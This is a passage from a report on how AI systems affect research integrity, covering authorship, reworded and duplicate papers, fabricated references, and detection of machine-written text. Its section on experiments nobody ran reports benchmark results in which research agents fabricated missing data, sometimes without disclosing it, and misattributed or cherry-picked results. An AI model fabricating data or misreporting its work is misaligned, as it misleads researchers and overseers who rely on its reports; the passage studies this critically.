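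The head of a large laboratory may also sign dozens of papers a year, and can do so responsibly if each paper has other authors who did the experiments and checked each other's work. A high number of papers is a warning sign in either case, but a lone guarantor has nobody to share the checking with. One person might manage to check a few dozen short papers a year on closely related data, but almost certainly not two or three a week on unrelated subjects.

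### Papers that nobody wrote

*Authorship and ChatGPT* argues that a chatbot's text has no author. Nobody intended to communicate anything by it, so a reader who wants a justification has no one to ask. A journal that accepted this view could replace the byline with a label saying which system produced the paper and who submitted it. Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, proposes a more modest role for the human, that of reporting what an AI system has produced.

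A label of this kind would accurately describe the one-prompt sleep paper, but the researcher would have little reason to choose it, since her employer counts papers that carry her name. The label might suit a company that wants to show what its system can do. Researchers who need publications would probably keep claiming authorship, and journals would have trouble proving them wrong. An authorless paper would still need a guarantor, so that readers could contact someone about mistakes.

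Copyright law uses "author" differently, to decide who holds rights in a work's expression, so a researcher who only analysed the data can be an author of the paper without any claim to its wording. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that an image could not be registered for copyright with an AI system as its sole author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, explains that works people make with AI's help may still have human authors in law, while some made entirely by machines may have none.

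### Ghosts, gifts and stolen names

Bylines were unreliable before AI. Some leave out ghost authors, such as a writer paid by a drug company, or include gift authors, who contributed too little to be named. Figures on how common this is are rough. *In Reply to Ross and Bibler Zaidi* describes a survey of scholars in one field, more than half of whom acknowledged that recent papers had authors who did not meet ICMJE's criteria. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* cites estimates that ghost, gift and coerced authorship may affect up to a third of the scientific literature in the European Union.

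The researcher who submits the one-prompt paper as her own work resembles a gift author, and the agent resembles a ghostwriter. The agent loses nothing by going unnamed, but readers are misled in much the same way. This case is worse because it is harder to find out how the work was done. An investigator can track down and question a ghostwriter, and a gift author usually has colleagues in the byline who know what happened. If an agent did everything, the only record may be a log file, assuming the researcher kept it.

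A forger can also use a real researcher's name without asking. Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, found an article in the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* that carried his name but that he had not written. For *False authorship* (2025), he downloaded the journal's articles and examined the 53 with the fewest in-text citations. At least 48 appeared to be machine-written. Because he had picked the most suspicious articles, that proportion does not apply to the whole journal. Some articles carried the names of researchers at prestigious institutions, apparently to make the journal look respectable and attract authors who wanted to lengthen their publication lists.

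Someone in Spinellis's position has not contributed to the paper, approved it or agreed to answer for it, and may not know that it exists. ICMJE recommends that editors send copies of all correspondence to every listed author. This can expose an outsider who submits a paper in somebody else's name, if the editor looks up the addresses independently rather than using those in the manuscript. It does not help when the journal itself is responsible for the forgery.

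## Copied ideas, reworded papers and missing credit

An LLM can produce a paper that contains someone's work without crediting them, whereas the forgers in Spinellis's case put a researcher's name on work that wasn't his. This can happen unintentionally, and the person who submits the paper may not know about it.

### How an idea loses its source

Publishers check for copied text with software such as iThenticate, which compares a manuscript with published work and reports what percentage of the wording overlaps. The software compares words, so a borrowed method described in new sentences gets a low score.

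LLMs train on enormous numbers of papers and routinely reword what they have learned, without a record of where each idea came from. A model asked for a new method may describe one from a paper in its training data and give it a new name. A research agent that has searched the literature may have retrieved the source and still not cite it. The proposal is fluent and has nothing in quotation marks, so a user who doesn't know the earlier paper has no reason to suspect that the idea is someone else's.

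Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tried to measure how often this happens. They asked 13 language technology researchers to examine 50 AI-generated research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote 36 of these as new proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier teams had chosen to publish, including ten papers from Sakana's first AI Scientist. The experts looked for sources and scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the earlier papers' authors to ask if they agreed.

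Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. Including six cases where nobody could reach the authors raises the figure to 36%. Five of the confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples, which their makers presumably considered good.

One of the five proposals described a way to estimate how certain an LLM is of its answers. Every part of the method matched part of a 2023 paper, with the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in the study that first produced the proposal had missed the overlap. They were judging whether ideas seemed novel and feasible, not looking for sources.

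Telling experts to assume plagiarism may have made them too ready to find it. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered four of the scores by at least two points, and the 24% takes this into account, but researchers may also be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. Gupta and Pruthi did not put any human proposals through the same search, so their study can't show whether people borrow less. It also doesn't give a rate for current models.

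The study also tested whether software could find the original papers behind 480 proposals that an LLM had deliberately disguised. When another LLM was given both the proposal and the original, it recognised the match about 89% of the time. When it had to find the original through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for one model and 69% for another. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, each checked 36 of the proposals and identified none of the originals. Finding the earlier paper is therefore harder than recognising it, including for a researcher checking her own draft.

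### Whole papers in new words

Hong (2025), in *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, describes the same problem in entire studies. Within a few months, Hong, an associate editor of a scientific journal, handled more than 20 manuscripts that turned out to be AI-generated rewrites of published papers. Their methods, figures and tables closely followed the originals. The plagiarism checker iThenticate found only 2–5% overlap with other texts, whereas genuine manuscripts usually show 10–15%, probably because honest researchers describe standard methods in standard phrases. The rewrites had replaced accepted scientific terms with vaguer ones.

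Nearly all these manuscripts listed one or two authors at a well-known university, but the email addresses were not from that university and Hong could not find the people. The motive is unclear, since publishing under a fake name will not get anyone promoted. Hong suspects that somebody was testing whether an AI system could fool editors, or perhaps trying to flood journals with misleading science, but has no proof of either. The journal rejected the manuscripts at once. Each was copied from a single paper, and Hong expects manuscripts that combine several papers to be much harder to spot.

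Researchers also reword their own papers. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a check in which the organisers of a large AI conference compared 22,423 manuscripts with one another and with submissions to nine other venues. The conference does not allow authors to have the same work under review elsewhere. The organisers mostly examined pairs of papers with at least one author in common, so they were looking for self-duplication more than theft. Software ranked the pairs by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and an LLM then compared the full text of the closest ones. Three people had to read both papers and agree before the conference rejected one that was not an exact copy.

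The organisers rejected 141 papers. Exact copies were easy to find, and the comparison with one other conference, NeurIPS, turned up 46. It took far longer to identify papers that present the same solution to the same problem in different words, which Wagstaff and colleagues call "obfuscated duplicates". Often both papers report identical results but give the algorithm a different name. In other pairs the methods differ slightly, and neither paper compares its method with the other's. If both claim to have the best method, the authors are in a position to know that at least one claim is wrong.

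Wagstaff and colleagues believe the true number of violations runs into the thousands. More than 17,000 pairs passed their similarity threshold, but people closely examined only 91. Many of the rest may be different papers on similar topics, and the team admits the threshold was arbitrary, so their estimate is an informed guess. They also think AI tools have probably encouraged the practice, since a model can produce another version of a paper in seconds. Because peer review involves some luck, submitting two versions gives an author a second chance at acceptance, but it also requires twice as many reviewers.

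### 411 papers from one survey

Repetition is easier to count when many people use the same data. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, looked for it in papers based on NHANES, the health survey behind the sleep example. They started with 15,597 records from January 2021 to July 2025 and kept 3,465 papers that linked a factor to a health outcome, both from lists they had drawn up. They counted a paper as redundant if an earlier one had paired the same factor with the same outcome in the same population, ignoring minor differences such as survey years or age limits.

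By this definition, 411 of the 3,465 papers (12%) were effectively redundant. They covered 156 pairings, most of which had only two papers, but the pairing of a dietary and lifestyle score with chronic kidney disease appeared six times within a year. The 411 include the first paper on each pairing, which may have been new when it came out, so 255 were repeats. The 12% does not apply to all research using the survey, because the lists concentrated on topics that paper mills were already known to favour. But the search relied heavily on matching titles and would have missed better-disguised repeats.

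The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of all papers using the survey roughly doubled. The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT but does not show that AI wrote any particular paper. Maupin and colleagues see no plausible explanation for the overall surge except paper mills selling near-identical papers to different customers. But they accept that one cannot tell from a manuscript alone whether it came from a mill or from a newcomer who had not read the earlier work.

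AI could produce repeat studies even without a paper mill. Two researchers in different countries might each ask the same agent for a publishable paper from the survey, and both might get one on sleep and blood pressure without either having copied the other. COPE's guidance on redundant publication deals with the same authors submitting to several journals, so it would not cover this case, or that of a mill whose customers appear unrelated.

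Better checks by editors would have caught some of the repeats, whatever their origin. In 67 instances, a journal published a pairing it had already published in another paper, and *Frontiers in Nutrition* accounted for 29 of them. A search of the journal's archive should have found the earlier paper.

Text-matching software would be unlikely to catch papers reworded by LLMs. Maupin and colleagues used LLMs to make near-duplicates of three published papers in about two hours each. iThenticate reported total overlaps of 14%, 19% and 26%, with no more than 5% from any single source, so none of the manuscripts crossed the usual warning level. This small demonstration is only an illustration, and the researchers do not suggest that the manuscripts would have got past a careful editor or reviewer.

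Repeated papers can also mislead readers about the evidence. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that used the survey to link low vitamin D to depression. A fourth, more thorough analysis found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, and the better one had two. Someone who counted papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion. Those three papers all drew on the same survey, so they did not independently confirm the link. The fourth paper reused the survey too, but it was worth publishing because it tested an explanation missing from the others.

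### Correct proofs and disputed credit

Credit can also be missing from work that is correct and important. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Lausson (2026), in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, reported that only five physicists could read the proof at first.

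The five formed a committee to check the result and its attribution. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was at first slightly too weak. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and accepted the proof. It also found that the construction was based on earlier human work that was "not properly credited". The people who did that work are not named in the statement.

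Both findings can be true, because the computer check tests only whether a proof is correct, regardless of who deserves credit for it. Lean would accept a correct argument copied in full from a colleague's notebook. Missing credit does not weaken the theorem, but it makes the AI's own advance look larger than it was. It also fails to point other physicists to the earlier human papers, which may be the easiest way into a long machine-written proof.

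A model can also find an old answer that its users mistake for a discovery. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in the literature, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Finding them was still useful because people had been listing the problems as unsolved.

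Unpublished work is harder to trace. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Scientific American reports Buckmaster as saying he does not know how the company reconstructed details of their approach so quickly. He says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him that the model had no access to his prompts, but would not say whether its training had included user data. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a denial that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could have influenced the system at all, including through training.

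Outsiders would need the company's records to check that denial. The wider question, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), is whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Buckmaster attributes much of his success to earlier papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and has said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Even if OpenAI's model reached the result without help from Buckmaster's prompts, any write-up of the result should still cite those papers.

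### What the person contributed

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October name no human authors and credit only the company, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records. People still contributed, since mathematicians had posed many of the questions years before and the company had to choose which problems to try and which results to publish.

Asking a question can be a major contribution, as with Poincaré, who never proved the conjecture named after him. How much a question contributes depends on how much thought went into it. A researcher who specifies what to measure and which result would prove her wrong has designed part of the study, while someone who asks for a publishable paper has specified almost nothing. A good question can still lead to a poor paper, as it did in the shadow evaluations.

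Selecting from AI output is a contribution if the person can explain the choice. A specialist who reads fifty AI proposals and picks the one that could settle a dispute in her field has used her knowledge, although the idea was not hers. Picking whichever result is statistically significant does not require that knowledge.

Checking can require as much expertise as research. The Yang–Mills committee had to work out what a theorem would have to say to count as the announced result. This was serious intellectual work, and the five physicists deserve credit for checking the proof, but not for discovering it. Someone who asks the question, selects the result and checks it thoroughly may have done enough to be an author, but should not claim to have found the argument.

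Authors can state which parts of a paper AI contributed to. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a mathematics paper on a related theory in two dimensions, lists seven lemmas and propositions that its authors used OpenAI models to prove. They say they reviewed these carefully and that the main ideas were their own, and they give the dates of talks at which they presented those ideas. They also mention "extremely helpful" conversations with ChatGPT about existing tools while the main ideas were taking shape, and that kind of help is much harder to itemise.

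### Whether to call it plagiarism

Plagiarism usually means presenting another person's words, ideas or results as one's own. "Misrepresentation" seems a more accurate word for passing off an AI system's work as one's own, because a model has no reputation or career to lose. An honest AI-use statement would correct the misrepresentation. The best argument of those who still call it plagiarism is that it deceives readers about who did the thinking. A student who buys an essay deceives a teacher in the same way, and has cheated even though the essay's writer agreed to the sale.

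An AI-use statement doesn't fix the problem if the model has reproduced someone else's idea. The originator loses credit whether a person copied the idea or a model reworded it, and readers are equally misled about what is new. Those harms are a reason to call it plagiarism even when the user didn't know the idea was taken. The argument against doing so is that plagiarism is an accusation about conduct, and researchers have always rediscovered or half-remembered things without anyone calling them cheats. Some ideas, such as comparing two columns of a public survey, are also too slight for anyone to own.

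A paper that uses someone's distinctive method without credit needs a correction and a citation, however the method got there. Whether the researcher did anything wrong is a separate question, which depends on what she knew and how carefully she looked for earlier work. Rewriting a published study to disguise it, as someone did with the manuscripts Hong received, is plagiarism by any definition. A researcher who searched carefully and missed an obscure source has made an honest mistake, especially when the available software misses so many sources.

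Failing to search for earlier work is harder to excuse now that researchers have documented the problem. A useful search has to describe what the method does, because the model may have invented the method's name. Anyone who had searched only for "resonance graph" would probably have missed the 2023 paper. Its authors recognised their method when Gupta and Pruthi sent them the proposal, so showing a draft to somebody who works on the same problem is also worthwhile.

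## Invented references and false results

An invented reference is a citation to a work that nobody wrote, and it usually looks like every other entry in the reference list. Researchers have counted invented references far more thoroughly than false results, because they can check whether a cited work exists, while a made-up result can look just like a real one.

### Why a model cites papers that do not exist

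An LLM writes by predicting which words are likely to follow the text so far. It learns the format of references easily because that format is rigid. If thousands of papers cite a work, the most likely next words are often the correct reference. For a narrow claim, such as one about sleep and blood pressure in night-shift nurses, the model may not have seen any suitable paper often enough to reproduce its details. The most likely words may then be the name of a well-known sleep researcher, a title made of the field's usual terms and a recent year. Prediction alone does not involve looking up the reference. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that the problem is therefore unlikely to go away completely, although some tools now make fewer such mistakes because their developers have added checks.

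The invented references in real papers fit this explanation. Some name real researchers, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that these researchers had 58% more citations than those named in genuine references from the same month and field. Famous names appear more often in the text models learn from.

A model connected to a literature database can copy a real record instead of predicting one, but *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that it may still garble or make up details while processing the search results. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chat tool except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical product, returned invented citations. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested models on questions about a type of children's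 surgery. All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations were only vague mentions of guidelines. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

AI tools can add invented references to a paper even when the user hasn't asked for any. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish one of his papers had inserted a fake citation, which then got past several layers of peer review. Researchers who ask an LLM only to correct their English should therefore check the reference list as well.

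### An audit of 2.5 million papers

That experience led Topaz to investigate how common the problem was. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published his team's audit of nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. The papers, which appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to the cited paper's record.

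CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the review team distinguished fabricated references from citation errors. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the details in the reference. When they differed, a series of filters removed false alarms, using AI to help recognise harmless differences such as shortened titles. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team recorded a reference error if the cited work appeared under another identifier, and classed the reference as fabricated if no database had it.

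Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from 2026, which the audit covered up to 18 February, it was one in 277. The twelvefold rise reported in many headlines refers instead to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51 at the end of 2025.

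At a rate of one paper in 277, someone who reads 1,000 papers can expect to come across three or four with an invented reference. At the 2023 rate, they would have had to read nearly 3,000 to expect one.

A review that pools 50 papers has roughly a one-in-six chance of including at least one with an invented reference (1 − (276/277)<sup>50</sup>, or about 16.5%), compared with less than 2% at the 2023 rate. The one-in-six figure assumes that all 50 papers date from early 2026 and carry the same risk. Most reviews also include older papers, which lowers the risk. A fake citation in a study's introduction would not change the review's pooled result, because the review combines the studies' results and not their reference lists, but it would be a good reason to look at that study's data more carefully.

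The audit probably missed many fabricated references. It left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. Practical Neurology notes that the team also did not estimate how many fabricated references the software had overlooked. About 91% of the references the software flagged as fabricated were correctly identified, so around 360 of the 4,046 may be real works.

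The audit could not determine what caused the fabricated references either. Eleven papers in one surgical journal, centred on the same two authors, contained 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene editing, which looks like the work of a paper mill. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Retraction Watch reports that Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, said the audit team had published too little detail about its methods.

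### Audits of preprints and conference papers

Zhao and colleagues used a different method and arrived at much larger numbers. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, PubMed Central, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). Even before ChatGPT, some titles matched nothing because databases did not list the work or software had misread the title, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trends continued to December, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

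For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fake references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. References without identifiers probably explain much of the gap. But such an estimate cannot show which references are fake, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate it.

Manual checks have confirmed invented references in conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Software flagged 2,950 of them, and manual checks confirmed invented references in 295. The number of confirmed papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). In 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs one of these conferences, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after human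 experts confirmed that some of the cited works did not exist. The numbers are smaller in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Citation audits can be badly wrong. In January 2026 a preprint reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. Its author withdrew the figure in November. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that the software had misread PDF files and treated damaged identifiers as signs of fabrication. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. Working from the authors' source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

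Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications. One had invented authors and an altered title, but its arXiv number was correct and led to a real paper on a method called Self-Refine. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checking tools on 104 references. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms but missed 15 bad references. The references came from only three documents, but if false alarms are usually anywhere near this common, a person has to check each flagged reference before an editor acts on it.

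### Real references that do not support the claim

Suppose the sleep paper states that short sleep raises blood pressure and cites a real trial of a sleeping pill that never measured blood pressure. The reference would pass every check described so far, so somebody has to read the trial to catch the error.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a "bigger and more important problem" than invented ones. Zhao and colleagues also think unsupported citations are more common, but nobody has a reliable way to count them across millions of papers. People made mistakes with references long before LLMs. Earlier reviews cited by Topaz's team found errors of some kind in about a quarter of the references in medical journal articles.

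### Experiments nobody ran and data nobody collected

An agent that lacks the data for its task should stop and say so. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, for example because a data file contained column headings but no data. Seven models from different companies attempted each task. The agent committed outright misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%). The share rises to 34.2% if runs with unsound but less serious behaviour are included.

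All seven models made up data when the data were missing, and differed only in whether they admitted it. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had the fewest outright failures, opened an empty file of machine readings and reported that it had 2,400 rows. It then gave a maintenance schedule and average vibration levels and temperatures for pumps that weren't in the file. When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions that pressed the models to finish, the models made up data just as often, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. Every task was designed to trap the models, so these rates do not apply to ordinary research. Stronger models have also come out since.

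Perhaps more often, a paper reports a real number but attaches it to the wrong result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. An LLM acting as judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. The researchers checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The sleep paper would contain this kind of error if it reported the result for all participants as the result for those who take no blood pressure tablets.

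Searching the agent's files for a reported number will not catch a misattribution, because the number is there. In the sample, such a search would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter checker that also compares the surrounding text with the source. Of the 85 claims it approved, 78 were sound, but it approved only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were sound too. The figure of 21 in 135 is also uncertain, because on a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge passed twice as many as the first.

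A paper can mislead even when every number in it comes from the experiment it describes. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research systems for four such faults, including choosing easy tests, letting test data leak into training and selecting favourable results afterwards. They found several of them and recommend that journals ask for logs and code along with any AI-generated paper.

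Tang and colleagues had FARS check its references and compare the numbers in its drafts with its saved results, but reviewers still found made-up results and invented references. Those reviewers had code or logs to check the papers against, which most readers of a journal article don't have.

Without those records, investigators look for traces of AI use in the text. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, has catalogued 1,054 cases of suspected undeclared AI use in academic publications. Being listed is a reason to check a paper's results, but it doesn't show that they are false, since an honest researcher may have pasted in a chatbot's wording without reading it.

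James Heathers, who investigates flawed medical research, found about 200 papers that share a few odd errors, such as "Kolmogorovor" for the mathematician Kolmogorov. He suspects that a paper mill sold them all as variants of one paper. They all report patient data, and if he is right, many of the patients may not exist.

### How an error stays in the literature

Researchers have observed the early stages of an invented reference becoming established. arXiv's moderators reject papers with invented references more often than other papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of these references still get through moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the suspect references remained after editing and peer review.

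Publishers rarely correct papers with fake references. By the time of the *Lancet* audit, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). They had corrected or retracted the other 1.6% for other reasons, and Rock-Torcivia reports that none of the corrections dealt with the fake references.

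Editors disagree about how to handle papers with invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want any such paper retracted, and arXiv can now ban authors for a year if they submit one. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented references, and would correct the rest. About 91% of the affected papers have only one or two invented references. Topaz's approach seems better for a study with its own sound data, because retraction would remove a result that never depended on the false citation. In a review article, however, the cited studies are the evidence, so inventing one is much like inventing data. Review articles also had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

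Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Sakai and colleagues suggest that some authors copy false references from Google Scholar or from reference-management software. If so, an author who never used AI could still cite an invented paper, though they have not shown how often this happens. Such copying could also weaken later audits. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently, so an invented paper would be counted as real if enough people copied the reference.

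Some later papers repeat invented references. Topaz has said that other papers and systematic reviews cite some of the invented references his team found, though Columbia Nursing gives no count. The same invented reference can also appear in two papers without copying, since both authors may have asked the same model.

Invented references could plausibly affect medical care, but this is unproven. The audit found fabricated references in 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, and the committees that write clinical guidelines rely on both kinds of study. None of these reports includes an example of a guideline that changed because of an invented reference. For that to happen, a committee would have to rely on a review whose conclusion depended on a nonexistent study that nobody had tried to read. Fabricated patient data would be more dangerous, because a review can pool invented numbers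 without anything looking wrong.

The idea that AI reuses false references is also largely conjecture. Developers train LLMs on the same open-access papers that the auditors examined, and a search tool may retrieve an invented entry as easily as a real one. Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will learn today's invented references, but they did not test this. In their survey of the field, Wang and colleagues describe such long-term feedback as "less directly observed" than other effects of AI on publishing. To demonstrate reuse, researchers would have to trace a particular false reference from a published paper into a model's training data or search results, and from there into a new paper.

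## How machine-written text is detected and counted

Invented references and leftover chatbot phrases expose only careless uses of AI. Most AI text contains neither, so researchers study word choice. This works well for estimating how much AI text there is across thousands of papers, because individual writers' quirks average out. An editor judging one paper can't average out its author's quirks, and a mistake can lead them to reject an innocent author's paper.

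### Words that became too common

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues set out the excess-word method in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). They compared how often each word appeared in biomedical abstracts with the frequency predicted from earlier years. Words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" became much more common during the pandemic because researchers had a new subject. The words that became much more common in 2024 were almost all stylistic, such as "delves" and "potential", which can be used on any subject, and the most likely cause was ChatGPT.

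*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses the word "these" to show how the minimum share of LLM-altered abstracts can be calculated. In December 2025, the word appeared in 50% of the abstracts studied, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. If LLMs account for the surplus of 17 percentage points, they must have altered at least 17% of the abstracts.

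The true minimum is higher. Even if LLMs put "these" into every abstract they wrote or edited, they could add it only to the 67% of those abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. A surplus of 17 points therefore requires LLM use in at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of all abstracts.

Counting a single word still misses every LLM-altered abstract that doesn't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count the papers that contain at least one word from a larger set, try sets of different sizes, and take the highest minimum that is statistically stable. With a good set, nearly every altered paper should contain one of the words, so the minimum should come close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, the method was never off by more than two percentage points.

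This method found signs of LLM use somewhere in the text of 89% of the biomedical papers published in December 2025. For 2024, it found them in 52% of full papers and 31% of abstracts. Earlier studies that only measured the surplus put the 2024 figure at 12–16%, so much of the difference comes from the method rather than a sudden rise in AI use.

Treating the result as an estimate rather than a minimum requires an assumption about how LLMs wrote the altered texts, as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out about methods of this kind. In this case, the assumption is that almost all of those texts contain a marker word. The baseline is also uncertain, because people pick up words from the AI text they read. Holzwarth and colleagues compared countries using a set of words that appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which gave an estimate of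 68% for 2025. That implies a human baseline of about 84%. If people's own habits had raised the baseline to 90%, the same calculation would give 50%. The estimate could also be too low, since some writers now avoid words that look like AI. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes to be small, and their estimates fit a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing.

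### Fitting a mixture

Weixin Liang and colleagues took another approach, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They treat a collection of papers as a blend of human and AI sentences and ask which proportions would best explain the words in it:

observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

Here α is the share of sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed. To estimate it, the researchers measure how often each word occurs in a sample of human sentences from before ChatGPT and in a sample of AI sentences on similar subjects. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of AI sentences and 4% of the sentences in this year's papers. An α of 20% fits, because 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%.

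Real papers contain thousands of words that each suggest a slightly different α, the share of AI-written text, so the researchers use maximum likelihood to find the value that makes the whole collection most probable. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) describes the method, which calculates (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x) for each sentence x, where P(x) is the sentence's probability as human writing and Q(x) its probability as AI writing. It then adds the logarithms of these values and picks the α with the highest total. When Liang and colleagues tested their models on blends of human and AI text in known proportions, the error was below 3.5%.

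The result depends on the AI sample, since a different model or prompt produces different words. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams reached estimates of 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts posted on arXiv in early 2024. The excess-word method needs no AI sample, but it depends more on the forecast of how people would have written without AI.

### Estimates by field

The newest figures vary widely between fields, partly because they measure different things. The table includes the word-based studies and a count by the American Association for Cancer Research, which ran a commercial detector on submissions to its ten journals, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Slashdot.

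| Texts | Date | Estimate | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, full text | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with signs of LLM use anywhere |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | Abstracts with signs of LLM use |
| Abstracts submitted to cancer journals | 2024 | 23% | Abstracts that probably contain AI text |
| Computer science abstracts on arXiv | September 2024 | 23% | Sentences that an LLM substantially changed |
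| Abstracts in the *Nature* group's journals | September 2024 | 9% | Sentences that an LLM substantially changed |

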